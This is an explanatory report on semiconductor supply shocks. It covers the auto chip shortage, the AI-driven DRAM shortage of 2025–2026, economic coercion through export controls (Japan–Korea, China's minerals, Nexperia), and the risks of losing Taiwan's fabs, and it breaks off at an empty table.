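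Demand for cars then came back sooner than the carmakers had expected. They were in the position of the carmaker in month 2 of the first table, and other customers had also taken their place at the fab. They had less influence over chipmakers than their size might suggest, because cars account for only about 15% of the world's chip consumption and personal electronics for around half. Chip stocks that might have covered the gap had run down during the factory closures of 2020. Delivery times quoted by the American chip company Broadcom rose from 12 weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks by April 2021. Long waits encourage buyers to order early and to order twice, although it is hard to say how much of the demand in 2021 came from such orders.

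Accidents then cut supply when chips were already scarce. A fire damaged a Japanese plant of Asahi Kasei in October 2020. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to three chip plants in Austin, Texas, and delayed their deliveries by several months. A month later fire struck a factory of Renesas, a Japanese company with 30% of the world market for car microcontrollers, and Renesas expected to need at least 100 days to restore normal production. American restrictions on China's SMIC had also sent some of its customers to TSMC and Samsung, whose lines were already full. If other plants had had spare capacity, they might have made up for any one of these losses.

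Toyota planned to cut its worldwide production by 40% in September 2021, and General Motors announced stops of a week or two at almost all its North American plants. Opel closed a German factory until the following year and temporarily laid off 1,300 workers. Forecasters expected the shortage to cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue in 2021. That estimate compares actual sales with what carmakers could have sold with enough chips, so it is consistent with car sales rising by 2.5 million over 2020. Despite the shortage, Toyota and General Motors made record profits in 2021, because buyers competed for the available cars and manufacturers could offer fewer discounts.

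Goldman Sachs counted at least 169 industries affected by the shortage. American banks, for example, took six to eight weeks to replace a payment card instead of ten working days. The shortage had mostly ended by 2023.

### The memory shortage of 2025–2026

The next big shortage arose because AI companies wanted much more memory than manufacturers were making, even though output had risen. Accidents and cancelled orders played almost no part. As late as May 2025, buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that Nvidia opened talks that month about its HBM for 2026, and that early prices were well below those of 2025. In the third quarter, cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and began to stock up on server memory for 2026 and 2027. Suppliers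 soon raised their prices sharply.

AI demand reduces the supply of memory for phones and personal computers in two ways. First, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in accelerators shares production lines with ordinary DRAM but uses more wafer area per gigabyte, so a line that switches to HBM produces fewer gigabytes. Second, AI agents run partly on general-purpose servers, which contain large amounts of ordinary DRAM. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) identifies these servers as the main platform for AI agents and reports that memory makers shifted capacity to them from PCs.

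Demand for HBM and demand for ordinary server modules pushed up the prices of both. According to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, server modules became more profitable than HBM. A memory maker could then tell an accelerator company that it would switch the production line to server modules unless the company paid more for HBM. *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reported that the shortage had spread from HBM to virtually all types of memory by the middle of 2026.

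The table gives TrendForce's forecasts of contract prices for ordinary DRAM, along with total DRAM industry revenue. The figures come from SemiMedia's *Q4 DRAM pricing outlook* (2025), TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) and the DRAMeXchange bulletin on AI servers.

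| Quarter | Forecast price rise over the previous quarter | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | – | $41.4 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | – |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | about $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | – | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | – |

The first two forecast rises alone would have nearly tripled the price in six months. Revenue figures support the forecasts. The industry's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.7 times its level a year earlier, and output could not have grown nearly that much. Prices also rose substantially in the second quarter of 2026, for which the table has no percentage.

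Memory prices rose this much because buyers found it hard to use less. A cloud company that has already paid for a building and a set of accelerators will pay a great deal for the memory it needs to use them. In *Forecast*, a study for the research firm Gartner, Pant (2026) expected supply to fall only 6.3% short of demand in 2026 and prices to rise by 125%. If the price rise closed that gap, a 1% increase in price would reduce purchases by about 0.05%. Pant also expected revenue to grow by 151%, which implies the industry would sell about 12% more memory than in 2025.

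### Who went short

The companies with the most money and the longest contracts did best. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that the largest cloud companies and the leading PC and phone brands had steady stocks in December 2025. Companies that assemble memory modules and those that build servers for ordinary businesses had severe shortages. Later the shortage affected consumers. Pant forecast that high prices would cut demand for memory in phones and PCs by 7%. By July 2026, phone companies were planning to raise prices and had become cautious about production, while makers of televisions and other cheap electronics were looking for new suppliers as the biggest memory companies abandoned that market.

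Several American cloud companies signed multi-year contracts that limit how fast suppliers can raise prices. By the end of 2026, such limits covered nearly half of all DRAM purchases, Yicai reported. Buyers without these contracts face above-average price increases. For example, if the average price rises by 12.5% and the half of the market under contract pays 5% more, the other half pays 20% more.

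Contracts may also explain why two reports seem to contradict each other. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cited industry sources in October who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. TrendForce found those makers' shipments were still growing. It would be extraordinary for total output to fall that much amid record prices and new fabs. But suppose a company raises its output from 100 units to 110, and its deliveries to contract customers rise from 50 to 80. Its other customers then get 30 instead of 50, a cut of 40%. If Han's sources were describing the supply left for smaller buyers, both reports could be right.

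Cloud companies were paying for the shortage too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that their capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory, including flash storage, would take up 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. That would mean that for every $100 of total capital spending in 2025, they would spend $105 on everything except memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027. Companies racing to build data centres seem unlikely to cut their spending on buildings, power and processors, so the forecast for 2027 is probably too high. Even so, a large part of the AI investment boom was paying for higher memory prices instead of additional compute.

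### Why memory makers hesitate to build

Memory has a history of booms and busts. High prices should lead memory makers to build more fabs, and all three of the largest were expanding in July 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). But when prices are high, several companies start building at about the same time, and the new capacity arrives together a few years later. Once a fab is built, its owner keeps it running as long as the price covers wages, power and materials, so a glut can push prices far below the level needed to recover the cost of a new fab. Companies then stop investing, which leads to the next shortage.

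A hypothetical fab costs $20 billion and runs for eight years. It earns $8 billion a year above its running costs during a shortage and $1 billion a year afterwards. If the shortage lasts for two years after the fab opens, the fab earns $22 billion in all, a profit of $2 billion before interest. If the shortage lasts for only one year, the fab earns $15 billion and its owner loses $5 billion. To decide whether to build, the owner has to guess the state of the market several years ahead to within a year. The owner also has to guess what other memory makers will do, because each new fab brings the end of the shortage closer.

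A shortage that everybody expects to be temporary can therefore last longer than one that companies expect to persist. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists future overcapacity among the risks of the current boom. Chinese expansion adds to the worry, since most of the capacity that Chinese companies are planning should become available within two years.

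Long-term contracts can reduce a memory maker's risk if they oblige the customer to keep buying. A cloud company that commits to buying a fixed quantity for several years shares the loss from a glut, so the memory maker can build with more confidence. A contract that limits the price without committing the buyer to a quantity does much less to encourage building.

### When the shortage might end

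In November 2026 TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise more slowly in 2027, by 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. That would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint Research expected prices to level off around mid-2027. Morales (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that TrendForce expected prices to fall in 2028.

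People who sell memory or depend on it gave longer estimates. Intel's chief executive expected another two to three years of shortage, according to TechRadar's *Can the RAM crisis get any worse?*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist*, reported that the chairman of Adata, which sells memory modules, thought the shortage could last another decade. Sellers gain when customers believe in a long shortage, because frightened customers sign contracts and build up stocks. A decade of shortage also seems unlikely given the fabs already under construction, unless AI demand grows beyond what they can supply.

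Independent forecasters have made mistakes in the other direction. In February 2021 the research firm IHS Markit expected that year's chip shortages to last through the third quarter, but they lasted well over a year longer. The main uncertainty this time is how much of the demand is for stock. DRAMeXchange reported in July that cloud companies were buying more memory than they could install because they expected 2027 to be worse. If they decided they had enough, they would use up their stocks before ordering again, and memory orders would fall much faster than the use of AI. This would repeat the first months of the bullwhip table just as the new fabs opened.

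### Market failure or rationing by price

When there is too little of something, a price rise directs the supply to the buyers who will pay most for it and rewards anyone who can produce more. A high price is therefore not in itself evidence of market failure. Economists use that term when companies' decisions waste resources, for example because part of the cost falls on people who have no say in those decisions.

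The shortage of 2020–2023 had some features of a market failure. Many of the chips that held up car production were cheap, and a carmaker would have gained by paying many times the usual price for the last one it needed to finish a vehicle. Prices rose, but waiting times and earlier commitments largely determined who got chips, so some capacity probably went to less valuable products. Carmakers had caused part of the problem themselves by cancelling orders, and in principle they could have paid for larger stocks. By contrast, firms two steps away from a failed supplier have no contract with it and usually no way of knowing that they depend on it, yet Carvalho and colleagues found that such firms lost sales too.

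Rationing by price describes the memory shortage better. Manufacturers shifted production to the customers who paid most, and others found ways to use less memory. Some server buyers switched from modules of 96 or 128 gigabytes to modules of 32 or 64. Markets normally deal with scarcity this way, though it hurt people who wanted cheap phones.

Because there are only three large memory suppliers, each has an interest in keeping supply tight, and DRAMeXchange mentions disciplined production cuts in memory for consumer electronics. But the suppliers were using that capacity for servers and increasing their total shipments, so the cuts look more like a response to higher prices for server memory than an abuse of market power, which idle production lines would have suggested. The stocks at cloud companies are harder to judge. Memory that sits in a warehouse waiting for a processor could have gone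 into phones and laptops in 2026. Holding it back makes sense if memory is even scarcer in 2027, but will have been a waste if the cloud companies have overestimated how much they need.

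## Cutting off supply as a means of pressure

Governments sometimes create shortages in order to hurt buyers. The memory shortage of 2025–2026 also hurt many buyers, but nobody started it for that purpose. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, describes economic coercion as pressure to make another country change its policies, and considers the European Union particularly vulnerable to it, especially to coercion from China.

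One way to tell coercion from other interruptions is to ask what would restore the supply. After a fire, deliveries resume once the owner has repaired the plant. An export ban that protects domestic users, as China's helium ban of July 2026 probably did, can end when the home market has enough. A coercive cut-off ends when the target concedes or the government imposing it gives up. Controls that deny a technology to a rival, such as American limits on chips for China, are not coercive in this sense if no change in the rival's policy would lift them.

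The test is hard to apply because governments rarely say what they want. They often require a licence for each shipment instead of banning exports. Officials can then approve licences slowly, speed up approvals when talks go well, and describe the procedure as a security check. This vagueness also makes it easier for the other side to give way, because it does not have to admit doing so.

### Where the leverage comes from

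The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of pressure in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both countries gain from trade, so each can threaten the other by offering to stop it. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) sums up Hirschman's idea of dependence as how hard it would be for a country to replace its partner, as both a supplier and a customer, if trade stopped. The threat works only if stopping trade would hurt the target much more than the country making the threat, and if the threatening country's government can make its own traders obey. Nazi Germany was in this position with Bulgaria, which sold most of its exports to Germany but supplied only a small part of Germany's imports.

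In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Payments, data and many goods pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can monitor what others do there or shut them out. To do this, it needs a hub that others can't easily bypass, and laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. A government with both can put pressure on a country it hardly trades with.

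No American company makes EUV machines, but ASML, which does, depends on American suppliers. Maggiori (2026) uses ASML to show how Washington can press a foreign firm to stop selling to Chinese customers by threatening its access to American technology. The firm will comply only if complying would cost it no more than the threatened loss. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds that a government gains power by coordinating threats across separate relationships. Suppose a toolmaker would lose $30 million by leaving the Chinese market, $20 million by losing its American parts, and another $20 million by losing its American bank. Neither threat alone would persuade it to leave China, but the two together would.

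When both sides suffer, they have a reason to bargain. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a cut-off as a negotiation in which the value of the target's concession is

x = ½ (L<sub>i</sub> − L<sub>j</sub>),

where L<sub>i</sub> is the political pressure that the crisis puts on the target's leaders and L<sub>j</sub> is the pressure on the leaders who began it. If these are 30 and 10, the target concedes something worth 10. The model also allows for a public that resents blackmail and tolerates some shortage before it blames its own government. If this lowers the pressure on the target's leaders from 30 to 20, the concession is worth only 5. A country can therefore resist coercion by reducing the harm, by strengthening its public's willingness to bear it, or by making sure that a cut-off would also be painful for the other side.

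### Why threats may wear out

Buyers who have lost a supplier will pay more to protect themselves against another cut-off. If a second source costs a company $10 million a year and a cut-off would cost it $200 million, the second source is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 5%. A company that had estimated the chance at 1% may raise its estimate to 10% after seeing a government cut off supply, even to another buyer. It then pays for the second source, which weakens the government's next threat.

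The same three economists develop this argument formally in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). Large scale and specialisation make a dominant country's products better and cheaper, which leaves its customers with poor alternatives and gives the country power over them. Other governments fear that power and move some business elsewhere. Each move shrinks the dominant country's network and makes it less attractive to the countries that remain, which may then leave too. Maggiori calls this a "fragmentation doom-loop". Although each government acts sensibly on its own, together they lose more of the gains from trade than their security requires. The dominant country can gain by binding itself to use coercion sparingly, because others will then stay in its network.

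Clayton and colleagues find that the power gained from controlling a supply rises disproportionately as a country approaches control of all of it, so modest diversification in a few key sectors could provide much of the available security. This is because a near-monopolist's first losses of market share greatly expand the alternatives. When a supplier with 95% of the market loses five percentage points, the supply available elsewhere doubles from 5% to 10%, whereas the same loss by a supplier with 50% raises it only from 50% to 55%.

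The process can be slow, however, and a government that gets what it wants within weeks may not care whether its customers have found other sources five years later. The government can also resume deliveries and lower its prices, which leaves the new producers without customers. It is also hard to tell whether a threat succeeded. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) recounts the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that targets almost never comply in full, and that the result of economic pressure should be compared with what would have happened without it.

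### Japan and the chemicals for Korean fabs

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. The following July, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in displays. Japan never made a formal demand. It said it was worried about South Korea's handling of sensitive goods and denied that the licensing rule was retaliation, although its officials mentioned the labour dispute when they explained why trust had broken down.

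The harm to South Korea was mostly anxiety and expense. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running with stockpiles, other sources and the licences that Japan started to grant in August. Japanese producers of hydrogen fluoride lost a large part of their Korean business, much of it to Korean firms such as Soulbrain. Japanese photoresist was harder to replace because photoresist makers adjust the recipe to a particular chip process, and Korean fabs continued to buy most of their advanced photoresist from Japan.

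Moon Jae-in, South Korea's president in 2019, did not give way. In March 2023 his successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced that a Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, would pay the victims. That month Japan lifted the controls on the three materials, and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. Yoon's plan was close to what Japan had wanted, but he had come to office intending to repair relations with Tokyo and might well have made the same offer without the controls. By then South Korea also had less to fear from the controls, at least for hydrogen fluoride.

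### China's controls on minerals

China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium. Gallium is used in power and radio chips, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. In August 2023, after the United States and its allies had restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines, China began to require export licences for both metals. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced further chip controls. In April 2025 it responded to President Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them.

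The rare-earth controls quickly caused harm. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of magnets. Over the next two months Washington and Beijing agreed on a truce in which China approved more licences and the United States again allowed the sale of chip-design software to Chinese customers. In October China announced much wider rules, which would have covered some foreign products containing only traces of its rare earths. Within weeks it suspended both these rules and its ban on gallium and germanium for American buyers under a new agreement. In return the United States cut tariffs and suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended American export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a firm on its blacklist. China's licensing requirements of August 2023 and April 2025 stayed in place, while the suspensions were to run until November 2026.

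China never made precise demands, but it obtained more than Japan had, and much faster. The episode also counts against the claim that coercion destroys its own power. Buyers had nearly two years' warning between the first controls on gallium and those on rare earths, and governments had talked for much longer about replacing Chinese minerals, yet China could still stop an American car plant within weeks. These minerals are hard to replace because gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and few companies outside China have the plants and skills to separate rare earths. A new producer must also expect Chinese prices to fall just as it opens.

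### Nexperia and the Dutch order

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips. It grew out of the chip division of Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Its fabs in Germany and Britain process the wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut them into chips, which they package and test. Before the dispute, about 70% of its European output passed through China.

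On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no government had used since 1952 (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The order became public on 12 October. For a year, Nexperia would need the government's consent to move parts of its business, dismiss executives or take other major decisions (Mishra, *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute*, 2025).

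Karremans explained his reasons to parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He said that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the man who controls Wingtech, was improperly moving equipment, money, technology and patents to a foreign company of his own, and that there were plans to close the European factories and laboratories or shrink them drastically once enough had moved. Karremans described the order as supervision and not a takeover, and said that normal production and exports could continue. He exaggerated in calling Nexperia the last company with capacity in Europe for such chips, since Infineon and STMicroelectronics also make mature chips there.

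On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that hears company disputes, to intervene. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of the company's shares under an administrator. The Dutch government calls this procedure completely separate from its order, and legally it is, but the state joined the case to explain the public interest. Wingtech objected to the state's role and told the Dutch Supreme Court that the judges had decided "in a single day" without hearing its side, Just Auto reported.

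Both decisions were made under the threat of American sanctions. The Affiliates Rule, which Washington issued the day before the Dutch order, would have cut Nexperia off from American technology because of its owner, and Dutch officials were seeking an exemption. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation. The court's summary, Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, lists indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", had broken agreements with the ministry and had restricted the powers of European managers. Zhang may have been trying to move the business out of Washington's reach, which would fit both the Dutch fear of losing the technology and Wingtech's claim that geopolitics drove the case. The court found good reason to doubt that he had run the company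 properly, but it has not ruled that he mismanaged it.

### China's halt to exports

On 4 October 2025 China began requiring a licence for exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Deliveries stopped while customers tried to find out how to apply. Karremans told parliament that the uncertainty and long delays had caused shortages and halted production at some companies. Honda, for example, stopped production at a car plant in Mexico.

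China wanted the Netherlands to undo its intervention and held the Dutch government responsible for the disruption. Karremans replied that export controls need a clear security reason. On 1 November Washington and Beijing announced that China would allow companies to apply for exemptions, as part of the wider agreement that also covered minerals. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after China began granting licences, and called the Chinese measures a show of goodwill.

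Karremans gave up less than this suggests, because Zhang remained suspended and Wingtech still could not vote its shares. He cited the court's measures as a reason he could safely suspend the order. Nexperia also still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. Saha (2025), in *Wingtech demands reinstated control of Nexperia*, reported that both the company and the Chinese government later demanded the reversal of the court ruling. A Dutch minister could not deliver that without overruling a court. China's pressure made Karremans withdraw sooner than he had planned, but a year later it had not restored Wingtech's control.

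### Why parts worth two cents gave so much leverage

In 2022 Nexperia sold about 100 billion parts for $2.1 billion, or roughly two cents each. A hypothetical car with 500 of them contains about $10 worth. If a government withholds enough parts for 100,000 cars, the supplier loses about $1 million in sales, but carmakers cannot finish vehicles worth $3 billion, at $30,000 each. In the bargaining formula, this puts the target under far more pressure than the side withholding the parts.

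Advanced chips give leverage because few companies can make them. Many companies can make diodes, but a carmaker must qualify a new supplier's diodes before using them, and no manufacturer keeps enough spare capacity to replace a supplier of Nexperia's size immediately. For the first few weeks, a carmaker that loses such a supplier has as few alternatives as an AI accelerator designer that loses TSMC. China's leverage came from packaging Nexperia's chips rather than making them.

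The two kinds of leverage differ more in how long they last. Building a replacement for TSMC would take many years, whereas *Europe's chip crisis* (March 2026), a review of the case by the law firm CMS, reported that car companies had already found solutions. Carmakers can also afford to stockpile such cheap parts, while few companies could afford to stockpile accelerators.

### A company in two halves

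Nexperia's production chain broke soon after the Dutch intervention. Its managers in Nijmegen say the Chinese units stopped obeying instructions in October 2025. Nexperia (2026) accused the Chinese units of refusing to pay for deliveries, taking official company seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts. It denied having completely stopped wafer shipments and said it was selling wafers directly to customers, who could arrange the packaging themselves. Wingtech blames the managers the Dutch court installed. It says it has put stable operations and deliveries first throughout and has shown the utmost restraint.

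Each half then began to replace what the other had supplied. Nexperia added packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and ordered from outside manufacturers, helped by a $60 million loan from the Dutch institution Invest International, according to Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders*. In September 2026 it agreed with Tata Electronics to make and package chips in India. Nexperia's *Company message* (2026) said in May that many product lines were reaching customers as usual and that deliveries of others should return to normal during the year. The Chinese half has lost its secure supply of European wafers and has announced products made on larger wafers than Nexperia's European fabs process.

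Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports the idea that threats lose their force. Nexperia became much less dependent on packaging in China in less than a year. But the Chinese units also need European wafers less than before, so Europe has lost some leverage too. Karremans had told parliament that he wanted to preserve this mutual dependence because it made supply more secure. He also argued that Europe would soon have lost its factories if he had done nothing, but this is hard to check while much of the evidence remains confidential.

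Wingtech also suffered. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 fell by 93% from a year earlier, Yicai Global reported, and it lost 623 million yuan after a profit of 1.5 billion. Part of the fall in revenue is probably due to accounting, since a parent company normally stops counting the sales of a subsidiary it no longer controls. But China had tried to reverse Wingtech's loss of control.

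### The courts in 2026

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan, the Chinese city where Nexperia has its main packaging plant, demanding 8 billion yuan in damages and the return of its control of Nexperia. The table lists the main court orders that followed, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026), Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) and Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

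| Date | Court | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Late August, disclosed around 1 September | Dongguan | Freezes 2.14 billion yuan of assets of Nexperia and its equipment arm, including stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029 |
| 2 November | The Hague | Forbids Nexperia's Chinese unit to use a Chinese judgment in the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights |
| 2 November | Dongguan | Forbids six respondents to sell or dilute shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, or to dispose of certain patents and other assets |
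| 11 November | Amsterdam (Enterprise Chamber) | Tells Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, financing and search for investors |

Nexperia also sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese units for an estimated $2 billion in a case filed in Amsterdam. It says they built a separate supply chain in China and used it to compete with the rest of the company. Wingtech rejects the allegations and the sum.

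Wingtech and the officials appointed by the Dutch court disagree even about what they discussed in private. According to Wingtech, the officials proposed a "Two Circles" plan, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took control of everything else and left Wingtech a minority stake. Wingtech called this expropriation and discrimination against Chinese investors. The officials say that Wingtech misrepresented confidential talks, that they are not trying to divide the company and that nobody has decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. They do intend to ask investors about buying a minority or majority stake. They argue that returning control to Wingtech could endanger Nexperia's survival because of export controls in several countries where Nexperia does business.

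The Enterprise Chamber ruled on 11 November that Wingtech's actions were an "abuse of law" meant to weaken the officials. According to Wingtech, most violations carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. The company plans to appeal and argues in Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) that a Dutch court has no right to stop lawsuits in China, that the ruling has no effect there, and that anyone who helps breach the Chinese orders may be liable under Chinese law.

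A company that buys a stake in Nexperia or licenses its patents could therefore be violating a Dongguan court's order even if an Amsterdam court allows the deal. That may deter partners that also have factories or customers in China. Splitting up Nexperia would not solve the problem, because the Chinese subsidiaries cannot be transferred before August 2029 unless the Dongguan court lifts its freeze.

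## What losing Taiwan's factories would mean

Car companies found other sources of simple chips within months of losing Nexperia's, but accelerator designers could not replace Taiwan's factories nearly as fast. Taiwan lies in an earthquake zone, and China, which claims the island, has not ruled out taking it by force.

### What Taiwan makes

Politicians and journalists often say that Taiwan makes 90% or more of the world's advanced chips. In January 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, put the share at 97%. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation by Mickle, describes that figure as slightly above industry estimates. Other counts are much lower, mainly because they cover different chips.

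Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* bases its figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm on BCG's 2021 figures. Bloomberg Economics (2026), using capacity data for 2024, puts Taiwan's share at 62% for cutting-edge logic and 31% for less advanced chips. In the OECD's wider category of logic below 20 nm, Taiwan has about 45% of capacity. *Wired for Resilience* (Harithas 2025) puts TSMC's share of the market for logic at 5 nm and below at about 90%, but that includes chips the company makes outside Taiwan, such as in Arizona.

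TSMC's 90% share is the most useful of these numbers for an accelerator designer, because capacity counts include Intel's fabs, which mostly make Intel's own products. Carmakers are less exposed because Taiwan supplies about 18% of their chips.

*Supply chains and geopolitical crisis* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2025) overstates Taiwan's share of the world's semiconductor production at 60%. The OECD's data rule out that figure, because China has far more capacity for mature chips than Taiwan and South Korea dominates memory. The 60% is probably Taiwan's share of foundry sales, which exclude companies that make their own chips.

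Taiwan's exact share of AI accelerator production is harder to determine because TSMC doesn't publish how many accelerator wafers it processes in Arizona. TSMC makes accelerators for nearly every designer except Huawei, which relies on Chinese fabs, and Mickle reports that TSMC's plants in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's. Taiwan therefore almost certainly makes most of the world's accelerators and nearly all of those designed outside China.

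Advanced packaging is probably even more concentrated. By October 2025 TSMC's Arizona fab had made its first Nvidia AI chip, but the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The firms that take TSMC's overflow, ASE and SPIL, are also Taiwanese. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth.

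### Earthquake, blockade, invasion and destruction

How long the world would go without Taiwan's chips depends on what stopped them.

| Event | How long it might last | Condition of the fabs afterwards | Main obstacle to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Minutes, with power cuts for days or longer | Mostly repairable | Inspecting and adjusting machines, replacing ruined wafers |
| Blockade | Weeks or months | Intact but possibly idle | Restocking and restarting |
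| Invasion | Months | Some damaged, with staff and utilities missing | Repairs, sanctions and the question of who controls the fabs |
| Deliberate destruction | Over quickly | Lost | Building new fabs and training their staff |

After an earthquake, toolmakers could fly in engineers and parts. The damage would be uneven, because TSMC's fabs are not all in one place. Mickle describes the industry as centred on Hsinchu in the north-west, but 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC is adding 3 nm fabs in Tainan, in the south. The power cut in Austin and the Renesas fire in 2021 suggest that recovery could take several months. A severe earthquake could cause both power cuts and fires at several fabs at once.

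China could begin a blockade by announcing customs inspections of ships and aircraft, then stop some cargoes and let others through. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, written with the German Marshall Fund, describes a mild case in which China tries to "quarantine" Taiwan's main ports for several weeks while American warships escort merchant ships through. Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade unlikely because it could lead to war without giving China control of the island.

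An invasion would probably include a blockade. Missiles aimed at military targets could hit nearby fabs, cyberattacks could cut off their utilities, and engineers might refuse to work. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war between the United States and China could plausibly last a few months.

The fabs could also be destroyed on purpose. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, says a US Army journal has advocated bombing TSMC's fabs during an invasion to keep them out of Chinese hands. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full production. Rebuilding fabs for an existing process would be faster if the engineers and their records survived, perhaps the three to five years that a new site usually takes. But TSMC would need to replace all its Taiwanese fabs at once, which could take longer because ASML can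 increase its output of EUV machines only slowly.

### Why an undamaged fab could still stop

A fab needs all its inputs, so it stops when the first of them runs out. If a fab has enough gas for 60 days, photoresist for 30 and electricity for 10, its time to survive is 10 days, and storing more gas or photoresist would not extend it.

Electricity is a particular worry because Taiwan depends on imported energy. In January 2026, when no blockade was expected, TSMC's managers called Taiwan's power supply their first concern when asked about limits on AI expansion, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. During a blockade, the government would have to divide a shrinking supply of fuel among fabs, hospitals and homes.

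Fabs also need helium, photoresist and other materials from abroad, as well as spare parts and visits from foreign toolmakers' engineers. A fab could postpone some maintenance, but its yields would fall and more of its machines would break down. If China cut the undersea cables, TSMC would struggle to receive new designs from its American customers.

Restarting takes time too. Suppose a blockade lasts three months and a fab is idle for the last two. The fab then needs a month to restock and readjust its machines, three months to process new wafers and another month to package and test the chips. Customers get the first chips from new wafers five months after the blockade ends, although the fab may be able to deliver some chips sooner if they were finished or partly processed when it stopped.

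The same dependence would limit what China gained by capturing the fabs. Foreign governments could stop deliveries of parts and chemicals, and Kumar cites reports that ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely. A captured leading-edge fab would probably produce little for years. Bombing it would therefore deny China little more, and the fab could not be restarted if Taiwan survived. This argument is weaker for fabs that make mature chips, since Chinese companies can supply more of what those fabs need.

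### What the loss would cost

The best-known estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Economics estimates how far GDP would fall in the first year. Rhodium Group adds up the business that a blockade would put at risk, but doesn't estimate how much of it would be lost. Mickle describes a confidential 2022 report by the consulting firm McKinsey for the Semiconductor Industry Association on what would happen if companies could not get Taiwan's chips. A study by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, whose results Magnier reports in the South China Morning Post, considers only sanctions.

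| Estimate | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
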